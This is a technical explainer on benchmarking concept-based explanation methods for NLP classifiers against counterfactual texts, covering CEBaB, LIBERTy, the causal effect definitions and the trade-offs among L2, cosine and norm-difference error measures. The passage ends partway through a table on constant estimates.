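# Scoring concept-based explanation methods against counterfactual outcomes: distance measures, random seeds and reported spread

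## Measuring a concept's effect on a model's prediction

A concept-based explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves in terms of properties that people recognise in its input, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, the work experience in a CV or a symptom in a message to a doctor. More common techniques give each word or pixel a weight, and the reader has to work out what the weights mean together. A concept-based explanation instead amounts to a causal claim, for example that the prediction would have changed by a certain amount if the food had been bad. To test this claim, one changes the quality of the food in the review, runs the model again and compares the observed change in the prediction with the claimed one.

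*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A classifier, called the explained model, takes this review as input and assigns a probability to each rating from one to five stars. The benchmark labels four concepts in every review (food, ambiance, service and noise) as positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text does not express the concept. In the lobster review, food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. A concept change sets one of the four to a new value and keeps the others fixed. Changing food from positive to negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." An explanation method receives the original review and a description of the change, but not the rewritten review, and has to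 estimate how the classifier's five probabilities would change.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the classifier gives the original review the probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25), in order from one star to five, and gives the rewritten review (0.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05). Subtracting the first list from the second gives

(0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.30, −0.20).

This vector is the reference effect, the output that the explanation method should have produced. Half of the total probability has moved from the four- and five-star ratings to the one- and two-star ratings, and the three-star rating has kept its share. The entries sum to zero because both lists are probability distributions. The vector could be reduced to a single number, such as the fall in the most probable rating (from four stars to two) or in the mean rating (from 3.70 to 2.25). The benchmarks mostly keep the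 whole vector, because two classifiers can show the same fall in the mean while moving different amounts of probability between the classes.

### Individual effects, average effects and the error score

Abraham and colleagues call the theoretical quantity behind this subtraction the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. For a model f, a text x and a change of concept C from value c to value c′, it is

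ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x).

Here u stands for the circumstances that led to the text, in this case one diner's evening at one restaurant. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's causal theory, marks an intervention, in which somebody sets the food to bad and holds the rest of the evening fixed. This differs from looking up other evenings when the food happened to be bad. E is an expectation, needed because the same diner on the same evening could have worded the complaint about the lobster in many ways.

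Nobody can average over all those possible reviews, so in practice a single text stands in for them. The empirical ICaCE is the model's output on one counterfactual text x′ minus its output on the original:

empirical ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x).

The vector in the worked example is an empirical ICaCE.

The population version is older. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it for image classifiers as

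CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ],

which is what medical statisticians call an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome. Their reason for wanting a causal quantity was that concepts occur together. If most training photographs of bicycles also contain cars, many techniques will offer "car" as an explanation for the label "bicycle", even for a classifier whose output hardly changes when somebody edits the cars out.

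Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial images that each contained one bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and in the biased version of the training set 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Flipping the colour of a test bar did not change the prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. They then applied TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) that represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. TCAV gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0, probably because colour and label were so strongly correlated.

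The empirical CaCE is the mean of the individual effects over all text pairs that share the same concept change. If a change raises the predicted rating of one review and lowers that of another, the two effects can cancel, leaving a CaCE near zero even though the model reacts to both. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual effect for their main score, reasoning that the most practical question about a model is why it gave a particular output for a particular real input. The later benchmark *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses individual effects to test local explanations, which concern a single text, and population effects to test global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a whole distribution of texts.

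The score itself follows directly. Over a set D of test pairs,

ICaCE-Error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist( reference effect, estimated effect ),

where Dist is any measure of how far apart two vectors are. Lower is better. The definition leaves Dist open, and Abraham and colleagues report three versions, which respond to the direction of the effect, to its size or to both.

This formula weights every pair equally, so a concept with many test pairs affects the total more than a concept with few. Toker and colleagues instead average within each concept change first and then across the changes, which gives a rare change the same weight as a common one.

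### Why the counterfactual text is missing

The diner wrote only one review. The review the same person would have written after a bad lobster cannot be collected, because it does not exist. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, describe this as a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they take from a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. The problem is that only one of the possible outcomes happens in any one case.

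Explaining a model's prediction is easier in one respect than explaining a patient's recovery, because a researcher can run the model on any text, as many times as needed. A doctor who gave a patient a drug cannot also observe the same patient without it. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes this point by noting that the causal system under study is the predictor itself. The step from text to prediction is therefore fully observable, and only the counterfactual text is missing.

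Counterfactual texts are hard to produce. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that predicts the sentiment of news articles, applied to a commentary full of loaded adjectives on a speech by Donald Trump. Measuring how much Trump's presence affects the prediction would require the same article about somebody else. But his presence also shaped the adjectives, the other politicians mentioned and probably much more, and it is not obvious which of these should stay. Feder and colleagues judged at the time that producing texts that differ in only one concept was still intractable in most cases.

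Wu and colleagues describe two substitutes for a true counterfactual, which they call approximate counterfactuals. One is a text that a person writes by editing the original towards a stated goal. The other is a text that someone else wrote independently and that happens to have the right concept values. CEBaB uses the edited kind as its reference, though researchers have since disagreed about how exact such human edits are.

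### The CEBaB dataset

Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review they received to meet a given goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any sign of what the writer thought of the service, while keeping everything else constant. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text for the concepts, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. A majority label is one that at least three of the five chose. In all, 254 people took part.

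The benchmark needs edit pairs, which are pairs of texts that come from the same original and differ in their label for only one concept. The original can be one of the two texts, but doesn't have to be. For the lobster review, the version with terrible lobster and the version that never mentions the food also form an edit pair, which can be used to measure the effect of changing food from negative to unknown. The pairs are unevenly distributed, with about 3,500 for food and about 1,600 for noise. Most of the noise pairs are between negative and positive, and only 208 are between negative and unknown.

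Abraham and colleagues put all texts derived from the same original into the same training, development or test set. Otherwise, a classifier could be trained on the text with "excellent lobster" and tested on the version with "terrible lobster". If any text derived from an original lacked a majority label, they moved all the texts from that original into the training set, so that every development and test text has a majority label.

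The training set has two versions. The inclusive version contains all 11,728 texts, and the exclusive version contains 1,755, one drawn from each family. The main experiments use the exclusive version because a model trained on an original and its edits could learn the causal effects by comparing them, and because real training data rarely contains such families.

### How the tested methods arrive at an estimate

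Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods. Three of them need only the explained model's outputs. Approx, a form of matching, looks for another original review with the concept values that the counterfactual would have, runs the explained model on it and subtracts the output on the review being explained. For the lobster review, the match would come from another diner who disliked the food and the service, liked the decor and did not mention the noise. A separate classifier predicts the concept values, since a user of the method would rarely have human labels. CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, subtracts the model's average output over all reviews with positive food from its average over all reviews with negative food, so every review gets the same estimate. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the concept values alone, then switches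 the value of food and reports the change in the regression's prediction.

TCAV and ConceptSHAP use the model's internal representations. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the representations of texts that express a concept from those of texts that do not, which gives a direction for the concept. It then measures how sharply each class output rises or falls as the representation moves in that direction. ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the concept to every possible combination of the other concepts and takes a weighted average of the changes in output.

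The remaining two methods remove the concept from the model's representation. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept. CausaLM, from Feder and colleagues, further trains a copy of the underlying language model with an adversarial objective that removes the concept and a second objective that preserves a related concept that might otherwise be lost too. Both methods estimate the concept's effect as the prediction from the altered representation minus the prediction from the intact one.

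These differences affect how the scores should be read. INLP and CausaLM can only imitate a change to "unknown", because deleting the food from a representation does not make the food bad. Like TCAV and ConceptSHAP, they do not take the concept's new value as an input, so each of the four methods gives the same estimate for the lobster review whether the food becomes bad or is left out.

Several of the methods were also originally designed for a different purpose. TCAV measured the share of texts that a concept pushes towards a class, and ConceptSHAP measured contributions to accuracy. Abraham and colleagues altered both to return a vector of effects for a single text, so the benchmark evaluates the altered versions. Toker and colleagues later considered both to be primarily global methods, and tested a combination of the two only as a global method.

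### The steps of an evaluation run

An evaluation in the style of CEBaB goes as follows.

1. Train the explained model to predict the label from the text. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three pretrained language models, and also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network. A large language model that answers from a prompt needs no training here.
2. Fit the explanation method on texts together with the explained model's outputs for them. Some methods also need concept labels at this point. None of the seven saw any of CEBaB's counterfactual training texts.
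3. Run the explained model on both texts of each test pair and subtract, which gives the reference effect.
4. Give the explanation method the first text of the pair and, where the method accepts it, the concept change. Record its estimate.
5. Compute the distance between the estimate and the reference effect.
6. Average the distances over the pairs.
7. Repeat the run with other random seeds and average again. Abraham and colleagues used five.

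Training the classifier with a new random seed produces a different model, which gives different outputs on the same two reviews. The reference effects therefore change along with the explanation method's estimates.

Toker and colleagues follow the same order but separate the data more strictly. In each of their three datasets, they train the explained model on 1,500 texts and the explanation method on another 500, and counterfactuals appear only in the test set.

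### The effect on the model and the effect in the world

The reference effect in step 3 comes from the explained model and does not use the human star ratings. CEBaB includes those ratings, so one can also compare an edit's effect on the model with its effect on human readers' ratings. The table gives the average change, in stars, when a concept goes from negative to positive. The model is BERT, and for this comparison Abraham and colleagues reduced its output to the single most probable rating.

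| Concept | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the two sets of figures as well aligned, and the concepts are in the same order in both. But service changes BERT's predicted rating by over 0.4 stars more than it changed the human readers' ratings. Part of that gap may come from the choice of reviews, since the human averages cover all parts of the dataset. If the gap is real, an explanation that puts the effect of service at about one star is accurate for the readers but not for the classifier, so it should score worse than one that matches the classifier.

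This is what "faithful" means in this literature. Toker and colleagues define faithfulness relative to the explained model, regardless of whether the model has learned a true causal relationship or a spurious correlation. The explanation methods therefore train on the model's outputs in step 2. A regression on the human ratings, however well it fitted, would estimate the concept's effect on the ratings instead of its effect on the model's prediction.

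Toker and colleagues' synthetic CV-screening task provides a clearer case than the restaurant reviews. They wrote the rules that determine each applicant's quality, so they know the true effects. To measure the effect of changing an applicant's age, they summed the absolute changes in class probability. Under the task's rules, the total is 0.913. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that judged the CVs without any training on them, it was 0.355, which Toker and colleagues suspect is due to the developer's efforts against demographic bias. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o's judgements has to give age the smaller effect.

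## Where the reference counterfactuals come from and how exact they are

The difference between the explained model's outputs on two texts isolates the effect of a concept only if nothing else that affects the output changed between the texts. If a crowdworker asked to make a review negative about the food also shortened the review, the reference effect includes the model's response to the shorter text. An explanation method that correctly estimates the effect of the food alone then gets an error above zero.

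### Images from a controlled generator

The coloured-bar images that Goyal and colleagues used come closest to a perfect reference. They controlled how each image was made, so they could flip a bar's colour without changing its position, its width or anything else.

Even here, the effect depends on how the images are made. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different intervention from photographing the street with a car in it, so Goyal and colleagues include the generating process in their definition. They also assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

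For images they could not control, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code plus a label for the concept. Keeping the code and switching the label produces a pair of images. But the network learns from the same correlated photographs as the classifier, so it may add a car when the label is set to bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore treated the effects measured from these pairs as estimates, and checked them against exact values in settings where they had full control.

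### Human edits in CEBaB

Nobody controls how diners write their reviews, and the labels that Abraham and colleagues collected for the edited reviews cover only the four concepts. Length, tone, strength of feeling and any other detail can therefore change without being checked.

Some pairs in the development set differ in more than the concept that was meant to change. In one, the original review complains that the writer's pasta was rubbery and the husband's was cold, while the edited version praises the pasta and drops the husband's dish. In another, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By majority label, the only concept that changes is ambiance, which goes from negative to unknown, but the overall rating goes from one star to five. A classifier that reacts strongly to this pair is responding to "hated" and "loved", yet the benchmark counts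 its reaction as the effect of leaving out the ambiance.

CEBaB includes a small check on this noise, using 176 pairs of edits that started from the same original and had the same goal. In 132 of these pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and most of those pairs differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major effect on the final rating. The noise matters less when they merge the five ratings into two or three classes.

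However, one star is about what the human rating gains on average when service goes from negative to positive, so it is not a small amount in this dataset. The check also uses human ratings, and the explained model's probabilities can change when the rating does not. Finally, the check only detects differences between editors. If most people who make a pasta dish sound good also drop the complaint about the husband's dish, their edits will agree and still change too much.

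### Tweets edited by GPT-4

Human edits are expensive, so for *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues built a second benchmark in which GPT-4 makes the edits. They started from tweets that people had already labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral on one of five subjects, including abortion, feminism and climate change. The concepts to explain are the writer's age, gender and job, each with two possible values (farmer or professor for job, for instance) and an "unknown".

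Gat and colleagues left 30% of the tweets unchanged. For the rest, they drew values for two of the three writer concepts so that the values correlated with the stance, then asked GPT-4 to rewrite each tweet to fit. GPT-4 then wrote six counterfactuals for each of the 500 test tweets, one for each alternative value of each writer concept.

Here the prompt tells GPT-4 to hold the remaining concepts fixed, but GPT-4 may follow it loosely. In a published example, a tweet in the voice of a teenage girl opens with "OMG, like". The counterfactual that makes her a farmer opens with "Gosh" and moves the scene to the fields. Her age should have stayed the same, but the counterfactual drops "OMG, like", one of the clearest signs of it.

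### Texts regenerated from a causal model

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues do not edit the original at all. They specify the whole process that produced it, change one value and run the process again. The specification is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it plus a random noise term. In the CV-screening task, the equations for education and work experience are

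E = round( 0.4 (R + A + G) + ε_E ), limited to the range 0 to 3,

W = round( 0.5 A + 0.3 E + ε_W ), limited to the range 0 to 2.

R, A and G are number codes for race, age group and gender. A Hispanic woman aged 24 to 32 has R = 1, A = 0 and G = 0. If her noise terms are ε_E = 0.4 and ε_W = 0.1, then her education is E = round(0.8) = 1, a bachelor's degree, and her work experience is W = round(0.4) = 0, two to five years.

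The text also depends on a persona and a template. The persona is a few invented facts about the applicant, such as a reason for choosing the career and a family anecdote. The template is an outline that Gemini, Google's language model, abstracted from real personal statements. GPT-4o writes the statement from the concept values, the persona and the template, without seeing the causal graph.

The counterfactual follows three steps that Judea Pearl laid down for such models.

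1. Abduction establishes the noise behind the original. Usually someone has to infer it from data, but Toker and colleagues recorded the noise terms, the persona and the template when they drew them.
2. Action sets the chosen concept to its new value. Here the age group becomes 45 to 55, so A = 2.
3. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on age, with the old noise. Now E = round(1.6) = 2, a master's degree, and W = round(1.7) = 2, which means 11 to 25 years of experience. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values and the same persona and template.

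The counterfactual applicant is older, better educated and more experienced. A CEBaB-style edit would have changed her age but not her degree. LIBERTy's reference therefore captures the total effect of age, including its effect through education and experience.

GPT-4o writes at temperature zero, so it always takes the most probable next word. Drawing words at random would add noise that nobody could record and hold fixed. Toker and colleagues report that with random draws, two prompts that differ in one concept value often lead to entirely different stories. The drawback of temperature zero is that each combination of concept values gives a single, rather formulaic text, but the personas and templates restore the variety.

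| Dataset | Kind of text | What the explained model predicts | Test pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and an HR officer | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 | 313 |

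The reference effect is exact by definition because GPT-4o is part of the specified process, so fixing all the noise leaves only one possible counterfactual text. The two texts can still differ in more than the concept. In a published CV pair, the applicant's socioeconomic status goes from low to medium, and the new version also adds that she has led teams and raised client engagement. In a pair from the disease data, the change removes slight weakness from the symptoms. The sentence about fatigue disappears, but the patient now finds it hard to keep up with her niece and nephew's "youthful energy", which sounds a lot like weakness. These changes count as part of the concept's effect under the LIBERTy process, but for somebody who wants to know how a model responds to socioeconomic status in general, they are noise, like a crowdworker's stray edits.

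Toker and colleagues also asked 13 annotators to judge the texts. The annotators could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values, and rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world. The CV data did worst, with 84.7% of the values found or inferred and a plausibility of 4.07. Toker and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. Annotators could not find or infer about one value in seven in the CV data, and changing such a value may leave little trace in the text apart from incidental rewording.

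They call their reference counterfactuals "silver". The counterfactuals would be "gold" by the standard of the specified process, but that process and the texts are both synthetic.

### How noise in the reference affects the scores

Suppose the true effect for a test pair is r, the benchmark's reference is r + e, and a method estimates m. If the noise e averages zero and is independent of m, the expected squared L2 error is

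E‖r + e − m‖² = ‖r − m‖² + E‖e‖².

The cross term from expanding the square, 2e·(r − m), averages to zero. The last term does not depend on m, so noise raises every method's expected squared error by the same amount and does not change the ranking. But a perfect method no longer scores zero, and the relative gaps between methods look smaller than they are.

Zero-mean noise is a reasonable assumption for one kind of error, which comes from the choice of wording. The individual causal concept effect is an average over possible wordings, so the error from using a single wording picked at random averages zero. One could estimate the constant from CEBaB's 176 double edits by running the explained model on both edits in each pair, taking the squared distance between its outputs, averaging over the pairs and halving the result.

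However, benchmarks usually report the plain L2 distance, and the guarantee does not hold for it. For example, suppose method A is exactly right on half the pairs and off by 1.0 on the other half, while method B is off by 0.52 on every pair. Without noise, A scores better, with an average error of 0.50 against 0.52. Noise of length 0.4 at right angles to the errors, equally often in either direction, raises A's errors to 0.40 and 1.08, an average of 0.74, but raises B's only to 0.66, so B scores better. The ranking changes because noise increases small errors more than large ones, so A's average rises mostly because of the pairs it got exactly right. The squared error would rank B first with or without the noise.

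Norm difference, which compares only the lengths of the two vectors, has a more systematic problem. Noise makes the reference longer on average, because

E‖r + e‖² = ‖r‖² + E‖e‖².

If the true effect has length 0.3 and the noise has length 0.4 at right angles to it, the reference has length 0.5. A method that correctly estimates the length as 0.3 then gets an error of 0.2, while one that overstates it as 0.5 gets an error of zero. The distortion is greatest for concepts with little effect, where most of the reference's length can be noise. This distortion may also favor matching, since an estimate from another diner's review contains its own noise and also tends to be too long.

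### When a method and the reference share a bias

The errors need not average zero. If editors tend to make the same unrequested change, the noise has a mean b, and the expected squared error becomes

‖r + b − m‖² + a constant.

The benchmark ranks methods by how close they come to r + b. A method that makes the same unrequested change therefore scores better than one that returns the true effect, and collecting more test pairs does not correct this.

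Results on CEBaB give some reason to suspect this. Gat and colleagues tested explanation methods that generate a counterfactual, run the explained model on it and the original, and subtract the outputs. Averaged over L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference, and over five explained models, the error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt and 0.52 for the best method based on matching. T5, a much smaller model they trained on CEBaB's pairs of originals and human edits, did better than ChatGPT, at 0.28. T5 may have learned the causal effect of food and service on a review, but it had certainly learned how CEBaB's crowdworkers edit, and the same pool of crowdworkers wrote the references.

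On LIBERTy the order reversed. Toker and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro write the counterfactuals and measured an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. That method averages over the three texts that a model trained on the prediction task represents most similarly. Gemini's counterfactuals had a higher error than this method on all three datasets.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the references were made. People and language models both edit by changing as few words as possible, so a language model can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editing, particularly when the texts are short and simple. LIBERTy's references instead come from rerunning a process. Gemini's edits depend on its predictions of what else a change of age would affect, and those predictions may not match the equations.

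The GPT-4 tweets fit this account. Their references are also edits, and generation again beat matching, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59. Gat and colleagues point out that a language model wrote both the references and the tested counterfactuals in that comparison. LIBERTy's references also come from a language model, but GPT-4o writes each text afresh instead of editing an existing one.

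GPT-4o wrote every text in LIBERTy, including the ones that the matching methods choose from. A matched text therefore comes from the same writer, the same kinds of template and the same equations as the reference, while Gemini's edit does not. Shared writing habits could favour matching on LIBERTy, though they may have favoured generation on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues give the common origin as a reason why matching does well.

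LIBERTy defends its use of synthetic texts on three grounds. Faithfulness concerns the explained model, whose reaction to a synthetic text is as real as its reaction to any other. Annotators found the texts coherent and the counterfactuals realistic. Language models also write a growing share of the text that classifiers will process in practice. The argument about faithfulness is sound and shows that LIBERTy measures real effects on a model, but it leaves open which method would rank first on texts written by people, where candidates for matching would no longer share an author with the reference.

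The benchmarks also differ in too many other ways for the reversal to be a clean test. LIBERTy's texts are longer, its concepts influence one another, and the matching method that works best on it has no close counterpart among the winners on CEBaB. When Gat and colleagues matched reviews with a sentence encoder trained to predict star ratings, the error was 0.66, the same as for choosing a review at random.

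The choice of prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that tells Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which may change as a result, and they describe it as the best of the four they tried. On the CV data, however, it had a higher average error (0.57) than the prompt they describe as fixing all other concepts (0.54). That difference of 0.03 is too small to explain a gap of 0.21. Distinguishing between the remaining explanations would require a benchmark with one set of originals and two sets of references, one edited and one regenerated.

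### Correcting for rewriting errors

Some rewriting errors can be cancelled without anyone knowing what they are. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and stand in for human preferences in training. To measure how much a property such as positive sentiment raises the score, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change that property. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as well, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the effect of the sentiment and the spelling together.

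Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a negative response with typos scores 1.0, correct spelling adds 0.5 and positive sentiment adds 0.2. The first rewrite is positive and correctly spelled and scores 1.7, so comparing it with the original gives an effect of 0.7. The second rewrite is negative and correctly spelled and scores 1.5, so comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, the effect of sentiment alone.

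Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates of average effects under two assumptions. The unrequested changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes, and they must add to the score independently of the property under study. An editor who becomes terser only when turning praise into criticism violates the first assumption. The second is harder to satisfy when the scores are class probabilities, because these cannot exceed one. Better spelling, for example, can raise a probability of 0.95 by less than it can raise one of 0.50.

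The correction also suits averages better than the individual effects that CEBaB scores. For a single text, the errors in the two rewrites may differ, and if they are independent, the comparison has twice the noise variance of a single rewrite. CEBaB already contains something similar, though, because some of its pairs are two edits of the same review. A habit that all crowdworkers share affects both texts in such a pair and partly cancels, whereas in a pair of an original and an edit it affects only the edit.

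## L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference

The ICaCE-Error needs a single number for how far the method's estimate m is from the reference effect r. Abraham and colleagues compute three such numbers, and Wu and colleagues and Gat and colleagues adopted the same three:

L2 distance = ‖r − m‖

cosine distance = 1 − (r · m) / (‖r‖ ‖m‖)

norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ |

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and r · m is the dot product of r and m (the sum of the products of their matching entries).

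L2 distance measures how far the estimated changes in probability are from the observed ones across all classes. It is zero only when the estimate is exactly correct. A difference between two probability vectors has a maximum length of √2, or about 1.41, which it reaches when all the probability moves from one class to another. The L2 distance between two such differences is at most about 2.83, when both have maximum length and point in opposite directions. TCAV and ConceptSHAP can return vectors longer than √2, so their error has no fixed upper limit.

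Cosine distance measures whether the estimate moves probability between the classes in the right proportions, regardless of the amount. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Direction depends on how the change is spread across the classes, not only on whether the rating rises or falls. In the lobster example, the reference effect of making the food bad was (0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.30, −0.20). An estimate of (0.25, 0, 0, 0, −0.25) also lowers the rating, but it moves probability only from five stars to one star, so its cosine distance from the reference is 0.37.

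Norm difference measures whether the effect has the right overall size, and runs from 0 to 1.41 for differences of probability vectors. Wu and colleagues describe it as the absolute difference of L2 norms, where "norm" means length. Papers usually shorten the name to NormDiff, which is easy to misread as "normalised difference", although the measure involves no normalisation.

The reference effect in the lobster example has length 0.505. The table scores four possible estimates of it.

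| Estimate | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.252 | 0 | 0.252 |
| Exact reverse of the effect | 1.010 | 2 | 0 |
| At right angles, same length | 0.714 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero (no effect at all) | 0.505 | undefined | 0.505 |

In the reversed estimate, bad food raises the rating by as much as it actually lowers it, so the norm difference is zero. One estimate that fits the third row is (0, 0, −0.135, −0.27, 0.405), which moves probability from three and four stars to five. Its size is also correct, but the change it describes did not occur. A low norm difference is therefore informative only alongside a measure that includes direction.

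Abraham and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, depending on whether the direction or the size of an effect matters more. Someone checking whether a CV classifier reacts strongly to age may care mainly about size, while someone who wants to know which applicants gain from being older needs the direction.

### How the three distances are related

Expanding the square of the L2 distance gives

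‖r − m‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖m‖² − 2 r · m.

Adding and subtracting 2‖r‖‖m‖ on the right turns this into

L2² = (norm difference)² + 2 ‖r‖ ‖m‖ × (cosine distance).

The squared L2 distance is the squared error in length plus a penalty for the error in direction. For the estimate at right angles, the first term is zero and the second is 2 × 0.505 × 0.505 × 1 = 0.51, so the L2 distance is √0.51 = 0.714.

Since the second term cannot be negative, L2 distance is never smaller than norm difference. The two are equal when the vectors point in the same direction or when one of them is zero. This term also grows with both lengths, so the same angle contributes more to L2 distance when the effect is large.

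L2 distance favours understated effects when a method's estimates of their direction are poor. Suppose an estimate has a cosine distance of 0.6 from the reference, which is about the best that any of the seven methods on CEBaB achieved for BERT with five classes. If both have length 0.505, the L2 distance is 0.553, whereas an estimate of zero would have scored 0.505. The best length for that direction is 40% of the true one, which gives 0.463. In general, the best length is the true length times one minus the cosine distance, or zero if the cosine distance is above 1. A method tuned to minimise L2 distance will therefore tend to report effects that are too small, and norm difference will show this.

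The identity holds for each pair but not for averages over pairs. Suppose a benchmark has two pairs, one with a reference effect of length 1 and one with length 0.1, and two methods that always get the length right. Method A is at right angles to the reference on the large effect and exactly right on the small one, and method B is the reverse. Both have an average norm difference of 0 and an average cosine distance of 0.5, but A's average L2 distance is 0.707 and B's is 0.071. The average L2 distance cannot be calculated from the other two averages because it also depends on whether the errors in direction fall on large or small effects.

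The inequality also holds for averages. If a table shows an average L2 distance below the average norm difference for the same pairs and weights, it contains a mistake.

### Zero effects, tiny effects and two classes

Cosine distance divides by both lengths, so it is undefined when either vector is zero. A language model asked to write a counterfactual may return the text unchanged, which makes the estimate zero. If the explained model returns a label without probabilities, the reference effect is zero whenever the label stays the same.

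Gat and colleagues' formula has no separate rule for this case, so the result depends on the software. Leaving out the undefined pairs favours a method that returns zero for difficult texts. Counting them as 1 gives an estimate of no effect the same score as an estimate in an unrelated direction. Abraham and colleagues' scores for CausaLM on the LSTM classifier may include such cases. With five classes, CausaLM's L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.76, and its cosine distance is 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 across seeds. Estimates of zero would produce these scores if undefined cosine distances were counted as 1, but tiny estimates in random directions would produce nearly the same scores.

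Even when the cosine is defined, it is unreliable for small effects. Suppose the wording of the reference counterfactual adds noise of length 0.05 at right angles to the true effect. A perfect estimate of the true effect then has a cosine distance of 0.005 if the effect has length 0.505, 0.29 if it has length 0.05, and 0.80 if it has length 0.01. The L2 distance is 0.05 in all three cases.

With two classes, cosine distance carries even less information. One class gains whatever the other loses, so every effect has the form (a, −a), and the cosine distance between two effects can only be 0 or 2. The average distance is therefore twice the share of pairs in which the estimate has the wrong sign.

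When Abraham and colleagues merged the star ratings into two classes, for example, their matching method, Approx, had a cosine distance of 0.75 for BERT, which means the wrong sign in 37.5% of pairs. Yet its L2 distance and norm difference were both 0.19. For vectors that point in opposite directions, L2 exceeds norm difference by twice the length of the shorter one. Because the two averages agree to within 0.01, the shorter vector in the wrong-sign pairs has an average length below 0.014, a change in probability of less than one percentage point. Either the reference or the estimate was typically close to zero in these pairs, so the poor cosine score comes mostly from the signs of changes too small to matter.

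### A shared starting point

Methods that substitute another text for the counterfactual, by matching or by generation, estimate the effect as f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is the substitute. Subtracting this from the reference effect, f(x′) − f(x), cancels the output on the original text:

r − m = f(x′) − f(x̃).

For these methods, L2 distance is the distance between the model's outputs on the reference counterfactual and on the substitute. The original review affects this distance only through the choice of substitute.

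Cosine distance behaves differently, because both vectors start from f(x). If the classifier gives the original review an unusually high rating, most other reviews will get a lower one. The reference and the estimate will then both point downwards, even if the substitute has nothing to do with the counterfactual. If the three outputs were independent draws from the same distribution, the expected dot product of r and m would be half their expected squared length, and the cosine distance would be roughly 0.5. When Gat and colleagues picked a random review with the new concept value, the cosine distance ranged from 0.54 to 0.64, depending on the explained model. For an estimate made from two unrelated random probability vectors, the distance averages about 1. A matching method with a cosine distance of 0.6 may therefore capture very little of the concept's effect.

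### Mean distance and squared error

Research on individual treatment effects commonly uses a measure called precision in the estimation of heterogeneous effects, or PEHE. Extended to vectors, its square-root form is the root mean squared error:

PEHE = √( (1/n) Σ ‖r_i − m_i‖² ).

For one pair, the root mean square L2 distance is just the L2 distance. Over many pairs, it gives large errors more weight than the mean L2 distance does, so the estimate that minimizes one score may not minimize the other.

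The difference is clearest for CONEXP, which gives every review the same estimate for a given concept change. The constant estimate with the lowest PEHE is the mean of the reference effects. The constant estimate with the lowest mean L2 distance is their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose changing the noise level has no effect on six of ten reviews and an effect of length 0.5, always in the same direction, on the other four. The mean effect has length 0.2, and the geometric median is zero.

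| Constant estimate | Mean L2 distance | PEHE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.200 | 0.316 |
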